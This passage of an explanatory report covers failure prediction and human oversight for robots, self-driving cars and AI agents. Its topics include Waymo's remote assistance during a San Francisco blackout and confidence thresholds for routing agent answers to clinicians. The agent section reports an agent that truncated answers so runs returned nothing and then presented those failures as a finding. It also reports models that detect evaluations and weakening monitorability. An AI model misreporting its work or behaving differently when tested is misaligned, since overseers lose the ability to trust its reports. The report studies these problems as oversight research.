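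Astra raised the policy's success rate from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. Some of the changes in individual scenes were due to chance, since in a control that only repeated the instruction, the policy solved 17 scenes it had failed on its own and failed 19 it had solved. The policy also failed in this control on all 11 scenes that it solved on its own but failed with Astra, so those failures can't confidently be attributed to Astra's interventions.

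Supervision raises the success rate only if it rescues more runs than it spoils. If b is the success rate without supervision and s is the share of failures rescued, the supervisor breaks even when

share of successes kept = 1 − s × (1 − b)/b

With Astra's rescue rate of 43.5 percent, the Xiaomi policy had to keep 68 percent of its successes for intervention not to lower its overall success rate, and it kept 90 percent. At the same rescue rate, a policy that already succeeded 95 percent of the time would have to keep 98 percent. Intervention is therefore harder to justify for a policy that already performs well, as the *RESCUE* results also suggest.

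#### Why interventions failed

Both the policy alone and the policy with Astra failed to solve 48 of the scenes. Astra intervened in 46 of these. The final obstacle was physical execution in 25 of the 48 scenes and a wrong decision in 13, and the team could not determine it in the other ten.

Shen and colleagues also looked at 35 scenes where Astra's first intervention came immediately after a recorded error. The robot later completed the affected step in 20 scenes and failed in 13, and two were unclear. In six of the failures, safety rules blocked a retry or handoff. In five, the policy couldn't find or select the right object after getting control back, and in two, nobody recovered a dropped object.

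In three of the 11 lost successes, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. This is an ordinary programming limitation that engineers could presumably fix. In another scene, the supervisor may have raised a false alarm when it told the robot to fetch a spatula the robot was already using to stir corn.

The robot succeeded more often in scenes where Astra only reworded the instruction (19 of 31) than in scenes that involved a takeover (20 of 65). But takeovers usually followed harder failures, so the comparison doesn't show that rewording works better for the same problem.

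Shen and colleagues conclude that supervision breaks down after the intervention rather than before it. The counts support this, but an intervention that comes too late would also look like a failed recovery. Replaying each scene from earlier moments, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did, could distinguish late interventions from failed recoveries. Of the two supervisors, Astra rescued 14 more scenes than Sol under the same rules, perhaps because it responded better or detected problems sooner.

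Waiting for Astra's answers took 87 percent of the running time. A simulated kitchen can pause during that wait, but a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating.

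## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

A self-driving car needs to warn its supervisor early, because traffic keeps moving while the supervisor decides what to do. Test drives provide training data for a predictor, since a safety driver sits at the wheel and the car logs every disengagement, when control passes back to a person.

### Predicting disengagements

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, used 2,549 disengagements from six months of test drives around Munich. The drives covered city streets and motorways in sun, rain, fog and snow. In some cases, the safety driver took over because the situation looked too dangerous or complex. In others, the car's safety system detected a problem, such as being too close to another vehicle, and returned control to the driver.

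The method has four steps:

1. Label the ten seconds before each disengagement "failure". Pick an equal number of ten-second stretches at random from uninterrupted driving and label them "success".
2. Cut each stretch into overlapping three-second samples with the same label.
3. Train three neural networks to tell the two kinds of sample apart. One uses the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn. Another uses differences between camera images taken a second apart, in which moving objects stand out. The third uses the paths the car planned to follow over the next three seconds.
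4. In use, average the three failure probabilities, smooth the result over three seconds and warn if it passes a threshold.

A car's planned paths can reveal trouble before its movement does. In one of Kuhn's examples, the car kept planning a lane change to the left but never made it, and the planned turns became sharper and sharper. The car finally planned to stop, and the safety driver took over.

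| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, steering and other vehicle data | 78.8% | 0.85 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.87 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.92 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.96 |

The combined predictor caught over 86 percent of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15 percent. Seven seconds of warning is useful to a driver who is already watching the road, but Kuhn cites up to half a minute for a driver who isn't watching to regain control.

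Half of the test stretches ended in a disengagement, far more than in ordinary driving. If a car disengages once an hour, only one of that hour's 360 ten-second stretches ends in a disengagement. The predictor would have about an 86 percent chance of catching that stretch and would raise around 54 false alarms in the other 359, so fewer than two in 100 of its warnings would be correct.

Choosing the successes at random also made the test easier, because the car drove faster on average in those stretches. The network that used vehicle data seems to have learned that low speed indicates failure. It tended to raise false alarms when the car drove slowly without trouble and to miss disengagements at higher speeds. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from distinguishing busy junctions from open road. A harder test would compare disengagements with uneventful passages through the same junctions.

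Some newer predictors use a driving network's internal activity. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Kuhn's results as a reason to compare these predictors with ones that use only the vehicle's motion. Speed and steering may already predict most failures, in which case internal activity is useful only if it improves the prediction.

#### What a disengagement proves

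Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement prevented a crash. Once the safety driver takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done, so a needless takeover gets the same "failure" label as one that prevented a crash. A "success" may also contain a mistake that the driver didn't notice or chose to let pass.

The AUROC of 0.96 therefore measures how well the method predicts takeovers. Predicting takeovers is a reasonable target for a system that alerts a human driver, but it is less suitable for a driverless car, which might learn to stop wherever a cautious test driver would have felt nervous. Engineers could replay the scenes in a simulator to estimate which takeovers were necessary, although the simulator would add its own errors.

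Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, labelled failures without using takeovers, by comparing a driving model's choices with those of human drivers. They trained a second model to predict, from the scene, when the two would differ. The comparison produces a label for every moment of driving, but a difference isn't always a failure, since two safe drivers can take the same bend differently.

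Training on a system's own failures seems to help. Kuhn also tested a method that needs no recorded failures and instead compares the car's steering with that of a separately trained network. The method had predicted Tesla Autopilot disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 percent accuracy. On the BMW data its AUROC was only 0.58, though Kuhn had much less data to train the steering network than the method's inventors did.

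### How a driverless car asks for help

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to notice a problem, so it has to detect its own uncertainty and contact a person at a remote centre. The American robotaxi company Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a specific question, an agent replies with advice, and the driving software can use or reject it. Waymo has not published how uncertain a car must be before it sends a question.

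California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who can give a car information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told a US senator that it allows its remote staff to drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by the senator's office.

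Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car that can't reach its agent in time, for example because the network fails, enters a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help. If the connection works but the answer is delayed, the car may wait instead. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that cars with a question about a dark traffic signal wait until an agent answers.

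Waymo reported that on 17 February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides each week. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose the most informative figure, which is how often their agents help the cars. Without it, outsiders can't calculate how much of the driving the cars manage alone or how close the agents are to their limit. A low ratio of agents to cars might mean that the cars rarely need help, or that they often have to wait for it.

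Even the number of requests for help would not show how many were necessary. Waymo has pointed out that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the agent's help to continue. The record looks the same whether the agent prevented a mistake or approved a crossing that the car would have made safely anyway.

Agents also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The companies had assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One case can't show how often the software fails to do this, but it shows that the software can't be relied on to reject bad advice.

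### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may still request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to cross.

The sequence below comes from Waymo's filing, dated 30 January 2026:

- **Noon:** The first signals go dark. For several hours, the cars have no notable problems crossing.
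- **About 3 pm:** Waymo begins returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings have lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. Agents take longer to answer, and some cars remain stationary at dark junctions while they wait.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its ride service and works faster to park the cars or recall them.
- **The next day:** Service resumes, except in areas still without power.

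Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop requiring outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 "robotaxis" stalled, but judging by Waymo's numbers, this appears to be a count of stops.

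Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or a parked car ahead. Waymo's earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. The cars could usually handle dark signals, but the exceptions were enough to block streets.

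SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The surge in requests had delayed responses to both the emergency line and the cars.

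Waymo's explanation, that a backlog of requests caused the trouble, is plausible and fits the hours of normal driving beforehand, but it may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have slowed or blocked requests. The filing doesn't mention the network outage. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

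#### Why a fleet can fail together

Suppose a company has 800 cars and each needs an agent 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once, and 17 agents would be enough well over 99 percent of the time. If a power cut raises the time each car needs an agent to 10 percent, about 80 cars need help at once, and the 17 agents can help only 17 of them immediately. If power cuts are rare, each car's average over the year hardly changes, so a test record based on that average would not reveal the risk of a shortage.

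The wait can also grow quickly. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 17 agents clear 34 requests a minute. At 44 requests a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait almost nine minutes for an agent.

According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the street could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if agents treat each request separately.

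The handover rule from probability theory explains why asking for confirmation became a poor choice. The rule is that a car should ask when its risk is above q + h/L, where q is the human's chance of failure, h is the harm from asking, and L is the loss from a failure. Suppose q is 1 percent and L is 100. When agents answer at once, h might be 1, so the threshold is 2 percent. If the car blocks a junction for minutes while it waits, h might be 20, which raises the threshold to 21 percent. A car that still uses the 2 percent threshold will ask too often when asking does the most harm.

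Waymo has made two changes that address this problem. It now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Dozens of these requests in a few minutes are strong evidence of a power cut, though a single one is not. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA adds that Waymo has given its emergency dispatchers more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems.

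Reducing the number of requests shortens delays but also removes human checks. Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. Neither of its accounts includes the number of unsafe crossings that agents prevented, so outsiders can't judge how much the old procedure improved safety.

The company was also slow to release unfavorable figures. Its first account, published within days, included the 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company withheld that number from the regulator on 9 January. It released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it declined to give the ratio of agents to cars, although a ratio can be calculated from its worldwide figures from February.

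### What regulators require

California and the United Nations adopted new rules for automated driving in 2026. California's took legal effect in stages from 28 April. The UN voted on 24 June to adopt Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles under a shared UN agreement, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

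| | California | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Operational design domain, road tests and a safety case | Safety management system, safety case and credible tests, including validated simulation |
| In service | Reports of crashes, immobilised cars, system failures and miles driven | Continuous monitoring and reporting |
| Remote assistance | Standards for staff qualifications and training | Left for later work |

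A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. A safety management system is the set of procedures a manufacturer uses to find and control hazards.

#### Before approval

California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to run a commercial service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles per phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates more than about 30 times the human rate, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

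The UN regulation also depends more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense for software that encounters too many situations to test one by one, but it requires regulators who can find the gaps in a manufacturer's safety case.

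San Francisco illustrates one such gap. An operational design domain normally describes the surroundings of a single car, such as roads, weather and speed. These could all be within their stated limits while hundreds of cars wait for the same small group of agents. A safety case for a fleet should therefore include tests in which many cars request help at once. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance and a common way to describe operational design domains among the UN working group's topics for later work.

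#### In service

California no longer requires disengagement reports from test fleets. Manufacturers must instead report hard braking during tests and system failures that cause a test driver to take over. This should exclude many takeovers that were merely cautious, but it may also exclude cases in which the software misjudged a situation without an identifiable malfunction. Those cases are important for training a failure predictor.

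Both test fleets and commercial services must also report immobilised cars. The California State Assembly defines an immobilised car as a driverless car that has stopped in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it. More than 96 percent of the long stops in San Francisco would not meet this definition, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission has a separate measure for stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

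Since July 2026, new rules have addressed another part of what went wrong by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare a restricted zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. The 30-second limit does not cover requests for help from a car waiting at a dark traffic signal.

The state can now restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or operation in certain weather. Previously, its only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke a permit. Partial restrictions are useful when a fleet has a narrow weakness, since a fleet that performs badly in fog could keep operating on clear days.

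Software updates complicate all these records. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, then changed how its cars respond to power cuts. Those miles are still evidence of how the cars handle ordinary traffic, but they include no test of the new response to power cuts.

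## Evidence from AI agents that do software and office work

An AI agent that does office work uses a language model to choose its actions, such as clicking a button, running a program or editing a spreadsheet. Most conditions that affect its competence are features of the task, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge the task requires. Engineers can assess these agents offline and online, as they do robots and cars, although developers sometimes replace the underlying model within weeks.

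### Predicting success before a task starts

The usual offline assessment of a language model is its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Used as a prediction, the average assigns every new question the same chance of success, easy or hard, so its AUROC is 0.5. An assessor is a competency predictor that learns from a model's past results and predicts whether the model will succeed at each new task from the task's description alone, before the run begins.

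Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors that use ratings of what each question demands:

1. A language model rates every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.
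2. The model under assessment answers the questions, and software records which answers are right.
3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict success from the 19 ratings.

For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved may be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The team rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the strongest.

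The same scales can describe a model's abilities. The team plots its success rate against the level of one demand, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. With an ability of 4 and a k of 1.5, the chance of success is 82 percent at level 3, 50 percent at level 4 and 18 percent at level 5. An ability of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with level 4 tasks.

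For comparison, the team trained one assessor on averaged word vectors, which summarize the words in a question as numbers, and another by fine-tuning a language model on the full text. They tested all three assessors on kinds of task included in training and on kinds left out of it.

| Assessor's input | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
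|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Full text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 4.3% | 7.5% |

When the team held out entire benchmarks, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell to 0.75 and its calibration error rose to 4 percent, while the other two assessors got much worse. The drop was largest for models that reason step by step before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The same shortage of failures makes it hard to train a predictor for a robot that rarely fails.

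These are strong results for predictions about single questions, but some of the AUROC may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones rather than from predicting which questions within a benchmark the model will get wrong. Also, few of the questions require an agent to act and respond to what happens.

Long tasks are a particular problem. As the team points out, ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, even though the arithmetic is no more advanced. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes 82 percent of ten-step tasks but only 13 percent of 100-step tasks. Agents that can correct some of their errors should do better.

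### When benchmark scores and real work disagree

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

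A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the updated GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below the updated Fable 5.2. The two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, so anyone who used the index to choose between them would have expected similar work from both.

An index can hide differences even between the benchmarks it combines. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the scores of the earlier versions by field. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone choosing an agent to write code would want the software engineering comparison. Rating Epoch's tasks on the demand scales might show whether those tasks require abilities that the benchmarks in the index rarely test.

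The 17-point gap is itself somewhat uncertain. With 11 tasks, as in October, a 50-point difference on a single task moves the average by 4.5 points. But the gap is too large for one unusual task to explain.

No model met the employee standard, and Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65 percent is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A manager who skimmed the report could have believed this finding, so the result was unsafe to use even though some sections met the requirements.

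The test also becomes harder as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The scores therefore understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results may also fail to carry over to real use if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The classifiers could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information about the difference, but not that the model behaves differently as a result.

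Newer models often mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 among the models that have done this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

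A figure that high leaves few runs for comparison. If a model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the most relevant test runs are those without suspicion, which would number only about 40 in 1,000. Even if none of those 40 showed misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, by the rule of three. Discarding runs in which the model voices suspicion is also an imperfect remedy, because more capable models may be better at concealing their suspicion, as Apollo Research warns.

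The problem is probably most serious for tests of honesty and safety, where a model could behave well because it expects to be examined. A spreadsheet formula is right or wrong whatever the model expects, although the model could still put in more or less effort. Monitoring agents in real use would help, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

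### Errors that agents correct themselves

A monitor that detects an error still has to decide whether to interrupt. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision with 1,259 recorded runs of agents that edited documents and spreadsheets, used websites and moved information between programs. It defined an error as any wrong state that might lead to failure, such as a misread requirement or a pointless loop. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark.

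In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. Without help, it detected the problem one step later and had reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

Agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52 percent, without help. The team's counts also give the average number of errors left uncorrected per run.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Corrected unaided | Uncorrected errors per run |
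|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 did, but Kimi made fewer errors and left slightly fewer uncorrected. A higher recovery rate alone therefore doesn't identify the better agent. GPT-5's figures come from different tasks and a different interface, so they don't show that it is worse at recovering.

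#### Why an error is not yet a reason to intervene

Suppose a monitor detects every desktop error immediately and calls a person each time. Of 100 calls, about 55 would be needless because the agents would correct those errors themselves. The median correction took two steps. If the monitor waited two steps and called only about errors that were still there, it would make about 73 calls, including the 45 about errors that the agents would not correct. The share of calls that were needed would rise from 45 to 62 percent.

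Some errors don't affect the result, since agents completed 21 percent of the tasks in which they corrected none of their errors. They completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they corrected all of them, but this doesn't prove that correction caused success, because easy tasks probably make both correction and success more likely.

Waiting to check an agent's action makes sense only if a later step can undo the damage. An agent can delete text it typed into the wrong field, but it can't take back a customer list it sent to the wrong address. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked beforehand, even if most of those checks turn out to be unnecessary.

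Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76 percent of later errors of the same type but only 48 percent of later errors of other types. They take this as a sign that agents learn from a correction within a task. But the errors agents repeat may often be easy ones, such as clicking the wrong field, which they would correct even without the earlier correction.

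#### Predicting which errors will last

The ReCoF method predicts, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will correct it. It uses the goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots where they exist. Three small models trained on past errors make predictions from the text, the images and the two combined. A language model separately estimates how hard the error will be to correct. A formula then combines these predictions, taking into account which model controls the agent.

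The following results, inferred from the published scores, cover 238 errors on desktop tasks kept out of training. A false alarm is a prediction that an error will last when the agent actually corrects it.

| Agent's model | Errors tested | Accuracy if always predicting correction | ReCoF's accuracy | Lasting errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 56% | 74% | 75% | 27% |
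| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 63% | 77% | 64% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55 | 67% | 77% | 59% | 14% |

ReCoF clearly beats the base rate for all three agents, though by less for those that recover more often. It scored 73 to 74 percent on macro-F1, the paper's main measure, which gives equal weight to errors that last and errors that the agent corrects. Asking a language model for a prediction scored 69 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62 for Kimi. ReCoF therefore had almost no advantage over this simpler method for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

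The test also gave every method the step at which the error began. In practice, a separate detector would have to find that step, and its misses and false alarms would add to ReCoF's. The team did not carry out any interventions either, and the *RESCUE* experiments with robots showed that outside help can't always fix a failure that the system won't correct by itself.

### How well agents judge their own answers

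An agent can also state how confident it is in its work. Chatrath and colleagues collected these statements from 16 agents that each audited 750 patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, applied the medical standard, and reported a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

The agents were right 66 to 76 percent of the time on the half of the cases used for development. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.71. More accurate agents were no better at recognising their own errors, with a correlation of −0.12 between the two abilities. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC but one of the lowest accuracies.

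Some agents were badly overconfident. On the half of cases where each was most confident, the three Gemini models were right only 75 to 79 percent of the time. One of them reported 100 percent confidence on 73 percent of cases, the highest share among the three. All the answers in its most confident half therefore had 100 percent confidence, yet at least a fifth of them were wrong.

Epoch's tests support the same conclusion. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and an agent with that preference is a poor judge of whether its own work needs checking.

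### Choosing which answers a person should check

Even a weak confidence signal can be useful if engineers measure how weak it is. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues developed, uses past results to choose an oversight policy, which is a rule for when a person steps in. For the medical audits, the rule is a confidence threshold. The system accepts answers at or above it and sends the others to a clinician. READY chooses and tests the threshold in five steps:

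1. Run the agent on all 750 cases and record each answer, its stated confidence and whether it is right.
2. Split the cases at random into 375 for development and 375 for the final test.
3. On the development cases, find the threshold that sends the fewest answers to review while meeting the reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points.
4. Freeze the threshold.
5. Apply it to the other 375 cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval meets the target.

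The team did not measure how well clinicians did. They assumed that reviewers would resolve 90 percent of the cases they received. With a target of 76 percent reliability for agent and reviewers together, four of the 16 agents had these results:

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone (development cases) | Sent to review | Accuracy of accepted answers | Combined reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
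|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 72% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 75% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review, or 960 extra cases for clinicians per 10,000 audits. This is mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

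Choosing cases for review at random gives a baseline. If Sonnet 5 is as accurate on the test cases as on the development cases, random review of the same share would give a reliability of 0.704 × 72.5 + 0.296 × 90 = 77.7 percent. Using the model's confidence to choose the cases gives 85.6 percent, about eight points higher. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation shows a gain of only about three points.

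The final test matters for GLM-5.2 because its measured combined reliability is just above the target, but 375 cases are too few to rule out a true rate below it. Better reviewers would not help, because they see only one case in nine. The margin in the third step makes this problem less common. Across a range of targets, it raised the share of policies that qualified from 46 to 95 percent.

Comparing agents at one target can still mislead, because an agent that states only a few different confidence percentages offers few possible thresholds. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different percentages and had to send every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus sent 62 percent of cases and MiniMax-M3 sent 34 percent, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Qwen sent more because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than the target required.

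#### What the qualification covers

An accuracy target of 76 percent allows nearly one error in four. When the target was raised to 85 percent, every agent had to send more than 90 percent of cases to review. Under the assumption about clinicians, no policy could exceed 90 percent accuracy.

Whether a policy qualifies depends heavily on that assumption. The last column of the table gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy still qualifies. Sonnet 5 would qualify even at a much lower rate, but GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if clinicians resolved 88 percent of their cases instead of 90. A hospital could replace the assumption with its own reviewers' measured success rate on the cases that the policy sends them.

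The held-out cases also come from the same source as the development cases, so they can't show what would happen at a hospital with different patients or record-keeping. Chatrath and colleagues attach each qualification to a specific version of the agent and its task. Engineers can recalculate from saved results if they change only the target or the assumed cost of review, but they have to run the cases again if they replace the model.

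Engineers can compare thresholds using saved results because the review happens after the agent has finished. Interrupting the agent halfway through a task changes what it does next, so engineers would have to run it again under each policy. They would need these new runs to establish whether interrupting the agent when ReCoF flags an error leads to more completed tasks.
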